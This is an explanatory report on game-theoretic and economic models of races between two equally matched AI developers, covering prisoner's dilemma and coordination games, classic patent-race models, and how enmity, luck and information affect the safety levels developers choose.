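# Races between two equal AI developers: models, experiments and evidence from real duopolies

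## What a race between two equal developers is

In a race between two equal AI developers, two firms start with the same capability and compete to build a more advanced system first. Each chooses how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. Economists call a market with two sellers a duopoly. Since about 1980 they have modelled rival firms racing to finish an invention. AI developers face the same pressures, but one firm could also cause an accident that ruins both, a hazard those older models don't include. The worry is that two firms that would both prefer to be careful will rush because each expects the other to.

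Real markets seldom have exactly two sellers. Some observers describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a near-duopoly, in which two firms dominate and several smaller ones trail behind. Most models of AI races still assume two players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) defend this simplification in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about rival states, on the grounds that few players have the computing power and talent to compete. They expect that adding players would make mutual restraint harder.

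### A two-by-two example

Suppose that Firm A and Firm B have equally capable systems. Each must choose between careful development, with full testing and some delay, and fast development, which skips part of the testing. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In game theory, the firms are called players, and "careful" and "fast" are their strategies. A firm's payoff is what an outcome is worth to it after accounting for everything, including the chance of an accident. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and Firm A's comes first in each cell.

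| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from going fast. A's best response, the strategy that gives it the most given what B does, is to go fast in both cases. The same holds for B, so both go fast and each gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. But each would get 3 if both were careful, so both would prefer that outcome. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

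If the payoff for going fast against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A's best response to a careful rival is to be careful (3 against 2), while its best response to a fast rival is still to go fast (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one with both firms careful and one with both fast. This is a coordination game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

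The way to encourage careful development depends on which game the developers are in. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the expected payoffs of each firm's two strategies. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. In the coordination game, careful development is worth 3p to A and fast development is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should be careful whenever p is above one half. A believable promise from B can raise p above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, careful development is still worth 3p, but fast development is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Fast development is therefore worth exactly 1 more whatever A believes, so a promise achieves nothing even if A trusts it completely. A fine of more than 1 on fast development does work, because it makes careful development A's best response to both of B's choices.

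The same fine would also settle the coordination game, whereas a promise settles only the coordination game. This is roughly why Askell and colleagues call that game, the stag hunt, the easier of the two to solve. Even there, a promise may be false, because a firm that intends to go fast earns 2 if its rival is careful and 1 if not, and so has a reason to promise care anyway. A therefore needs some way to check its rival's promise. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also says that verification is the hard part, and that once each side is sure of the other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement.

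### What turns one game into the other

The example simply assumed that the 4 became a 2. Roussel and colleagues derive a similar change from the harm a disaster would do. In their model, each side either races or pauses. Racing against an equal that pauses raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent at the settings used here. But a side that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both sides lose an amount C. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. A side that pauses can still win, and without this risk, so if both pause, one of them wins safely. For two equal sides, their formulas give the following payoffs to the side named first.

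| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause against pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Race against pause | 0.572 | 0.327 |
| Pause against race | 0.060 | −0.185 |
| Race against race | 0.275 | −0.025 |

At C = 1, where losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a coordination game when C rises above about 1.6. At C = 3, for example, a side should pause if it thinks the chance of the other pausing is above about 48 percent. When C is above about 8.9, pausing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

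Two working papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe a similar progression for firms. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when the risk is low relative to profits. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. As the danger rises, restraint also becomes possible, and eventually racing by both firms at all times is no longer an equilibrium. The agreement is some evidence for this progression, since the models differ in timing and in the choices open to the players, but all three assume that both players know how large the danger is.

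Most of the disagreement over which game the AI race is comes from that assumption. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses the opposite label, but its result also depends on the size of the risk, which game theory can't settle. In that paper, countries accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't.

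The same two firms can be in different games depending on whether being "careful" means stopping development or only slowing it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the worse it is to lose safely, the higher C must be before a mutual pause can hold. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds anything, so the loser's payoff doesn't affect when the game becomes a coordination game. A side thinking of breaking the pause has no competitor to lose to and weighs only victory against doom. If V is the value of winning and D the size of the loss from doom, the game becomes a coordination game once the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D). This threshold is 50 percent if V and D are equal and 10 percent if D is nine times V.

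The payoff table also has to cover the whole race, because the payoffs from a single round can be misleading. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game of many rounds. In each round, unsafe development earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Two unsafe players do better in a single round than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma (game theorists call this Deadlock). But unsafe rounds add to a player's chance of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, with a prize of 100 that players split if they finish level, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of not losing everything. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones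 once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models, uses the same payoffs.

### Three meanings of "equal"

The two firms in the example were equal in every respect, with the same capability, costs and options. Models often assume equality in only some respects, which vary from model to model.

Some models give the developers the same *expected* ability. In Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model, each team's capability is drawn at random from the same range. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, gives each firm an equal chance of winning only on average over all the draws. In any particular race one firm is ahead, and if the firms can see the gap, its size affects how much safety the winner chooses.

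In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can observe the other's capability, and several of the main results assume that the firms start level. If one firm pulls ahead in the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Two firms could also be level without knowing it, and then each would act on its guess about the other's capability.

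Two developers are equal in the weakest sense if the same rules and costs apply to both. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that swapping the firms' names swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else. One firm can still be far ahead of the other under identical rules. In the experiment by Domingos and Han, all players face the same payoffs, but some fall behind within a few rounds.

### Why modellers assume equality, and what it costs

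Assuming the developers are equal simplifies the mathematics, because one firm's calculation applies to both. It also separates the effects of rivalry from those of being ahead or behind. In an unequal race, a leader may slow down because it has time to spare, and a laggard may cut corners because it is behind. When the two are equal, anything they do that a lone developer would not must come from having a rival. Abraham and colleagues, who model two symmetric countries with the same information, have the related aim of separating the risks that come from the technology from those that come from incentives.

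Assuming that the developers are equal leaves out the effects of a lead, and even a modest lead can matter a lot. In the model of Roussel and colleagues with C = 2, two equal sides face a coordination game and can hold a mutual pause. Suppose one side instead has a lead that gives it a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader would still keep the pause, but the laggard does better by racing, so the mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium. The leader's best response to a racing laggard is to race as well.

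An equal race may not be the worst case. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, as the gap widens, the leader needs less fear of disaster to pause but the laggard needs more, and a mutual pause requires both to be willing. Askell and colleagues take the common view that close frontrunners will find it harder to cooperate, because each gains more by defecting. Roussel and colleagues also describe the temptation to cut corners as greatest when the sides are neck and neck, but their formulas support this only for the leader.

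### Faster, or less safe?

A choice between "careful" and "fast" combines two separate questions, whether rivalry makes developers faster and whether it makes them less safe. A firm with a rival might hire more engineers and finish sooner with as much testing as before, or it might cut testing to save money and finish no sooner. Askell and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that companies could agree on a level of investment in safety and still compete in research.

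They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make an established industry bear more of the cost of its failures. If that is right, competition could make firms move faster in many industries but lower safety mainly in those where other people bear the cost of accidents.

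Many models assume a fixed link between speed and safety, so they can't be used to study how one affects the other. Roussel and colleagues assume that more safety means less capability, which makes the faster side in their model necessarily less safe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a constant pace and the firms choose only their speed. Older models of research races include speed but not disasters.

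Both questions also need a baseline, and the natural one is a developer with no rival, which may still accept some danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the more advanced of two rivals always develops the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and the effect of rivalry is any development beyond that point.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can expose a bad inference, such as concluding that no agreement could hold because everyone is racing. It cannot show that the assumptions are true, and Roussel and colleagues list several of their own that are false: the players choose only once, they have only two options, and each nation acts as a single rational agent.

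In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they can observe whether people or language models behave as the equilibrium predicts. How well the result applies to AI companies depends on how closely points in a laboratory game resemble the stakes those companies face. Data from real duopolies come from firms with their own money at risk, and can show whether firms with a close rival launch products faster or have more accidents. But such firms are rarely equal, and an accident at one rarely destroys the other.

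The conduct of AI firms is the most direct evidence but the hardest to interpret, because there are few firms and nobody can observe how the same firms would behave without rivals. Their public statements are even weaker evidence. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer such a pause. Amodei's preference fits both the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma, because in either game the players would rather both be careful than both be fast. Hassabis's answer leans towards the coordination game, because the question assumed that his competitors would pause. A firm's behaviour when it knows that its rival has already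 slowed down would be better evidence than either statement.

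## Theory: how two equal firms race when nothing can go wrong

Economists designed the older models of research races with patents in mind, and recent models of AI races build on them. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, keeps the competitive pressure of the older models and adds the risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) draws on the same older papers to model competing AI labs.

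### Buying a chance of discovery

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. That spending determines its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm working alone at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year would wait two years on average. The first firm to succeed gets a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. Loury's firms pay the whole cost of their research at the start, while those in Lee and Wilde's 1980 paper, which has the same main title, pay as they go until one succeeds. Vickers's Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), sets out both versions in the same notation.

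The two-firm case is easy to solve in Lee and Wilde's version. Let h be Firm A's hazard rate and k Firm B's. Suppose that research at rate h costs h²/2 a year, so that doubling the rate costs four times as much. While the race lasts, A gains hV − h²/2 a year on average. The race ends at rate h + k, and A discounts the future at rate r. A's expected payoff, W, is therefore

W = (hV − h²/2) / (r + h + k).

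B's hazard rate appears only in the denominator. A faster rival makes the race more likely to end before A's research succeeds, but it doesn't make that research less productive.

A discovery brings A the prize but also ends the race, so A gives up W, the value of still being in it. A slightly higher hazard rate is therefore worth V − W per unit, and its marginal cost is h. A does best where the two are equal, at h = V − W. (Setting the derivative of W to zero gives the same condition.) Two equal firms choose the same rate, so k = h, and substituting the formula for W gives

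1.5h² − (V − r)h − rV = 0.

With V = 1 and r = 0.1, each firm chooses h = 0.696 and expects 1 − 0.696 = 0.304.

Now suppose the firms choose their rates together to maximise joint profit. A discovery by either firm ends the race for both, so the pair gives up 2W, and the condition becomes h = V − 2W. This leads to h² + rh − rV = 0, and each firm chooses a rate of only 0.270. The table also shows a firm with no rival and a race among three firms, using the same prize, costs and discount rate.

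| | Hazard rate of each firm | Average wait for the discovery | Expected payoff of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm, no rival | 0.358 | 2.79 years | 0.642 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 0.270 | 1.85 years | 0.365 |
| Two rivals | 0.696 | 0.72 years | 0.304 |
| Three rivals | 0.809 | 0.41 years | 0.191 |

One firm working alone would wait 2.79 years for the discovery. Even without rivalry, two laboratories under one owner would cut the wait to 1.85 years, and rivalry cuts it further, to 0.72. The two rivals make the discovery about 2.6 times as fast as they would under a joint plan, but each earns about 17 percent less.

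The joint plan is hard to keep. If A sticks to 0.270, B's best response is 0.567, which raises B's payoff from 0.365 to 0.433 and lowers A's to 0.249. Each firm is tempted to break the plan, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but here a firm's best choice depends on its rival's. The faster the rival goes, the faster the firm wants to go.

Impatience explains little of this speed. As the discount rate falls towards zero, two firms with a joint plan have less reason to hurry, and their hazard rates also fall towards zero. Two rivals still choose a hazard rate of 0.667 each, because a firm that waits risks losing the prize to the other.

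Loury's version leads to the same conclusion about two rivals. With the same numbers and a single payment of h²/2 at the start, each rival chooses about 0.50, against 0.26 under a joint plan. When a third firm joins, each firm speeds up in Lee and Wilde's version, from 0.70 to 0.81, but slows down in Loury's, from 0.50 to 0.46. The total rises in both. Vickers warns against reading this as a direct contradiction, since Loury's cost is a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's continues until someone wins. He also sketches a mixed case in which firms buy laboratories in advance and pay researchers until the race ends. In that case, another firm could raise or lower each firm's research. AI developers also have both kinds of cost, so these models don't show whether a third developer would make the first two hurry more.

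"Too fast" in these models means only that the firms would earn more joint profit by going slower. Joint profit doesn't include the benefits customers may get from an earlier invention.

### Why neither firm can get ahead

In both models, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it is doing now. A firm that has searched for two years without success has the same chance of discovery next month as one that started today and spends as much. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless. So two firms that start level stay level until one wins.

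Letting the firms change speed during the race makes little difference. In a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum that allows this, research speeds up over time. Vickers attributes the speed-up partly to her discounting costs but not the prize, and partly to a fixed end date. When he discounts both and moves the end date far into the future, the firms choose the same constant speed as in Lee and Wilde's model, because each day without a discovery leaves them in the same race as the day before.

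Vickers concludes that these are not really models of races, because in a race past effort matters. Studying leads and laggards requires a model in which progress accumulates.

### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises with experience. Each firm either works, at a fixed cost per unit of time, or drops out for good. The prize would cover one firm's research costs, but not the costs of both if neither drops out.

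Suppose that A starts one day before B. Both would lose money at first. If both kept working, A would always have a day's more experience, so it would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on A would stay, and B, still facing a loss, would have to leave. B can foresee this, so it never starts. Even an hour's lead would have the same effect. B might have won if it had stayed, because discovery still depends on luck, but it could not have overtaken A in experience.

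Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result when progress is certain. Two firms take turns to pay for an advance towards a finishing line. Suppose A is close enough to finish profitably in a single move and B is not. Whatever B does, A can finish on its next turn, so B gives up and A proceeds at its own pace. If both are close enough, the one whose turn it is finishes at once. The same reasoning, applied backwards from the line, covers positions further away. The winner usually behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only on its first move, if at all.

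When the firms are level, the one that moves first makes a large advance to a position its rival can't profitably challenge, and from then on it faces effectively no competition. As the gaps between moves approach zero, the set of level positions shrinks to a line, under some technical conditions. Whether firms are level depends on more than their distance from the finish. A firm that is further back can still hold the stronger position if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. According to Vickers, the theorem extends to more than two firms, so a lead discourages rivals in those races too.

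### When the laggard can catch up

A lead matters less when the follower can overtake. In one of two examples from Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, and a firm must make a preliminary invention before working on the final one. The less experienced firm may get lucky in the first stage and become the favourite. So when the prize can't repay two firms for racing to the end, the follower may still compete throughout the first stage or until a certain date, or it may never start, depending on costs and probabilities. It won't stay in the race without a chance of becoming the favourite, even if it has a good chance of winning.

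In the other example, progress is certain, but each firm learns of its rival's latest effort only one period later. A firm can take one step at a low cost or two steps at more than double that cost. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total wins, and if they have taken the same number, each has an even chance. The table applies the paper's formulas to a prize of 10 and costs of 1 for one step and 3 for two, when the leader has one step left.

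| Position of the other firm | Leader's average spending | Other firm's average spending | Leader's payoff | Other firm's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| One step behind | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Two steps behind | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

When the firms are level with one step left each, both take two, because a firm that took one would lose to a firm that took two. A firm one step behind would give up if it knew the leader would take two steps, but the leader would rather take one if it knew the follower had given up. Both therefore randomise, and the follower tries to catch up 40 percent of the time. A follower two steps behind can't draw level before the leader finishes, so it spends nothing. Because catching up depends on the delay, any follower drops out as the delay shrinks towards zero, and the firms compete only when they are exactly level.

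In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) make progress uncertain and let each firm vary its effort during the race. In their main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In his thesis, Vickers works through such a race, in which the first firm to complete three stages wins. Effort h is again a hazard rate, now for completing the next stage, and again costs h²/2. There is no discounting and the prize is 1.

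| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.598 |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.498 |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.239 |
| 2, 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.718 |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.628 |
| 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Total effort falls whenever a gap opens or widens and rises whenever it closes. When one firm completes the first stage, total effort falls because its rival's effort drops by more than a third, while its own barely changes, from 0.299 to 0.308. Total effort also depends on how close the firms are to the finish. A firm with one stage left and a rival with two work harder in total than two level firms with three stages left. A fair comparison between close and distant rivals therefore has to hold the distance to the finish fixed.

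Two firms that start level with three stages to go can each expect to gain about 0.22 of the prize after spending, because together they spend more than half of it on the race. A firm with one stage left has about an 80 percent chance of beating a rival with two left, but the rival keeps working.

The follower continues here but quits in the 1985 model partly because, with luck involved, it can always hope that the leader gets stuck. It also continues because, with a cost of h²/2, the first bit of effort is almost free, so some effort is always worthwhile. In the model with the one-day lead, a firm must pay the full running cost or leave. An AI developer that needs a vast data centre to take part at all looks more like a firm in that model.

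The effect of a lead also depends on whether the firms' luck is independent. Vickers points out that if both firms face exactly the same uncertainty, the one with less knowledge has no chance of making the discovery in the immediate future, because its rival found nothing at the same stage. This suggests that a lead should discourage a follower more when both firms pursue the same method than when they try different ones.

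### Races that never end

All of these races end with a single discovery, whereas AI developers release one system after another. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studies two firms that keep innovating, where the leader's advantage is the number of extra innovations it has made. He finds that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm far enough ahead invests to put its lead out of reach. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling too far back to recover. In the three-stage race, by contrast, a leader two stages ahead could relax because it was about to collect the prize.

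Whether equal firms stay equal over a series of races may depend on how they compete for customers. In another of Vickers's models, two firms bid in each period for a patent on a better technology, which gives the winner lower costs. If price competition is intense, the low-cost firm has more to gain from the next patent and wins every time, so one early success leads to dominance. If competition is milder and each improvement is modest, the high-cost firm can have more to gain, and the lead changes hands.

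### Predictions to test

The models' most widely supported prediction is that two evenly matched rivals go faster than would maximise their joint profit. This holds whether firms pay in advance or as they go, and when there are more than two firms. The main exception is Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, in which competition can stop affecting the winner after one move. Researchers can't observe the joint optimum directly, so in real markets they have to test a proxy, such as whether firms speed up when a rival appears.

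Two further predictions are that firms spend most when they are level and that a gap lowers their total effort. These are easier to check because they require measuring only spending and the gap, but they depend more on the details of the race. Hörner's result contradicts them for races without a finish, although Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, found that in laboratory races of this kind, close rivals invested the most. For races with a finish, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. If a gap does lower effort in real markets, evidence from a leader and a distant follower will understate how hard two equal firms would race.

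## Theory: choosing a level of safety once

In the races that Loury and his successors modelled, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of a disaster that leaves both teams with nothing. Each team chooses once how careful to be, and a careless winner may cause the disaster. Several later models, including the one by Roussel and colleagues, build on this work.

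### The model with two teams

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score builds its system first. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. The loser's safety level affects only who wins the race.

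The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, the strongest possible team taking full precautions scores 0, the same as the weakest possible team taking none. At a higher μ, strong teams can take more precautions and still outscore weaker ones.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

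Enmity (e) rises with a team's hostility to its rival and falls with its fear of disaster, so a team that dreads a disaster has low enmity even towards a rival it hates. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −3. Losing leaves it 1 worse off than winning, and a disaster leaves it 4 worse off, so e is 1/4. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a disaster at −C, so in their terms e is 1/(1 + C).

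### How much the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about information. With *no information*, neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains the team esε/μ. It also costs ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and now has a less safe system. The gain and the cost balance at

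s = μ/(2e),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With *private information*, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. Stronger teams choose more safety, which uses up part of their advantage and brings the teams' scores closer together. A team can then overtake more potential rivals with a small cut in safety, so cutting is more tempting. The equilibrium is s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the level every team would choose if none knew even its own capability, and all weaker teams choose less.

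With *public information*, both teams know both capabilities. Let d be the leader's advantage in capability and s its safety level. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below s − d, and it then expects about s − d. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which means when s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = d/e,

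or full safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and a disaster has a probability of 80 percent. The follower chooses 0.1, which makes the scores level (the leader wins such ties), and this threat stops the leader from being any safer.

The table gives the average probability of disaster over all possible draws of the two capabilities.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
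| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The risk is lowest in every row when the teams have no information. Which of the other two cases is riskier depends on μ and e. Adding teams raises the risk both when they have no information and when they have public information.

### A known tie

If the two teams are exactly level and know it, the leader's formula gives d/e = 0, so neither team takes any precautions and a disaster is certain.

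If both teams start at full safety and e = 1, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If A cuts its safety to 0.99, it wins for certain and expects 0.99. B's best reply is to go slightly lower, then A's is to go lower still, and so on until both reach zero. Neither team can then prevent a disaster by restoring its own precautions, because it would lose the race to a rival whose system is certain to fail.

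Even slight enmity between the teams is enough for this to happen. At e = 0.01, two fully safe teams each have an expected payoff of 0.995, but a team that cuts its safety to 0.999 wins the race and raises its expected payoff to 0.999. A greater fear of disaster doesn't prevent this, because it only lowers e, and any e above zero gives the same result.

Sharing the prize also fails when the teams are exactly level, though it helps when one leads. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models developers who promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If they pledge half, and regard money going to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls by 37.5 percent, so a leader can be fully safe with a smaller lead. Two level teams still choose zero safety unless they pledge the whole prize.

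The race resembles a price war between two sellers of the same product, which economists call Bertrand competition. If every customer buys from the cheaper seller and the two have equal costs, each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. A seller with lower costs can keep the whole market by charging just less than its rival's cost, so its profit on each sale is about equal to its cost advantage. Similarly, a leading team with e = 1 chooses a safety level equal to its lead. Unlike price cuts, which benefit customers, the cuts in safety benefit nobody.

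In practice, two competing sellers often charge more than cost, because some customers stay with the more expensive seller and sellers who will meet again have reason to avoid a price war. The result for evenly matched teams depends on assumptions similar to those under which price falls to cost. The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes its policy conclusions conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

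### The smallest cut decides the winner

In this model, the team that is ahead always wins, however small its lead, so research involves no luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two states competing for a dangerous military technology, with the same payoffs as before, but the state with the lower score can still win. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much the scores matter. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches certainty.

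Their model has no simple general solution when both capabilities are public, but it does have one for two level states. If both have safety s and one makes a small cut ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is again worth es, and the cut again costs ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for e = 1, along with what a state would gain by cutting its safety by 0.1 while its equal made no cut.

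| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after a cut of 0.1 | Safety level of two equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

So zero safety is an extreme case, but the danger remains even when luck plays a fair part in who wins. When cutting safety by 0.1 raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to only 62 percent, two equal developers still choose a safety level that gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. Luck also makes lower enmity useful when the developers are tied, because halving e doubles the safety level they choose, up to a maximum of 1.

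The model of Roussel and colleagues also includes luck. At the settings used earlier, its contest is the same as this one with m = 10, but its players can choose only full safety or a level of 0.85. This restriction makes restraint look more stable. At C = 3, a mutual pause can hold when those are the only options. A side that could choose any level would gain by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.97, which raises its expected payoff from 0.500 to about 0.506. The pause would then fail, and two equal developers would settle at 0.8. Both would choose full safety only if C were at least 4. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep when any breach has to be a large one.

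### Only the winner's safety counts

A losing developer can also cause an accident, for example while testing its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

This can remove the zero-safety equilibrium when e is below 1. Suppose there is no luck, e is 0.5 and the loser's safety level makes up a quarter of overall safety. If both teams have chosen zero, one can switch to full safety and lose the race. Its rival's system then succeeds with probability 0.25, which is worth 0.125 to the loser. If it had stayed at zero, it would have got nothing.

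But sharing responsibility also weakens each team's reason to be careful, because a team bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the outcome. With e = 1, two equal teams that contribute equally to overall safety each choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's counted. At m = 10, they choose 0.1 instead of 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk, averaged over all draws, rises as the loser's share grows, whatever the states know about each other.

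### The choice is made once

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little at a time in response to the other. But a team that can watch its rival's cuts can also threaten to respond to them, or wait to see whether they stop. The model allows neither, because each team chooses its level of safety only once. For the same reason, a team can't become more careful late in the race if the danger turns out to be greater than it thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms adjust their speed over time, two firms that are level can both pause.

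Modeling safety as a single choice is more realistic for decisions that are hard to reverse or observe, such as how much testing to fit into a fixed schedule, than for a race that lasts years and includes many releases.

### Is information dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. The evidence is stronger for the claim about teams learning more about their own capabilities.

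Learning about one's own capability is harmful in both models. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that private information is never safer than no information, however much luck affects the race. This result has little practical use, because no developer can choose to remain ignorant of its own ability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now know much more about where they stand because they test and rank every new AI model, although these rankings exclude systems still in training.

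Whether developers should reveal their capabilities to each other depends on which of two opposite effects is larger. Teams that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to cut safety, while teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the table of average risks, public information is safer than private information at μ = e = 0.5 but more dangerous at μ = 2 and e = 1.

Luck makes openness safer relative to secrecy, because it reduces what a close rival gains from cutting corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskiest when m is below 6, and public information is riskiest above that. At m = 6, cutting safety by 0.1 gives a team a 65 percent chance of beating an equal rival. The extra danger from openness is also limited. With no luck, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of 0.49 in this example whether information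 is public or private.

In *Information in risky technology races*, a forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. This is accurate for openness compared with secrecy, but not for knowledge in general, since ignorance is still safest. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

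These averages cover many possible pairs of teams, most of them unequal in capability. Openness does well on average because teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, but two equal developers don't get this benefit. With μ = e = 1 and no luck, two teams in the middle of the capability range each choose a safety level of 0.25 if they keep their capabilities secret, because each thinks it may well be ahead or behind. If they reveal them, both choose zero. An argument for transparency based on the average race could therefore be wrong for two equal developers, particularly if small advantages usually decide who wins.

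A wide gap may not be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before they know how to control the risks. In the model, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

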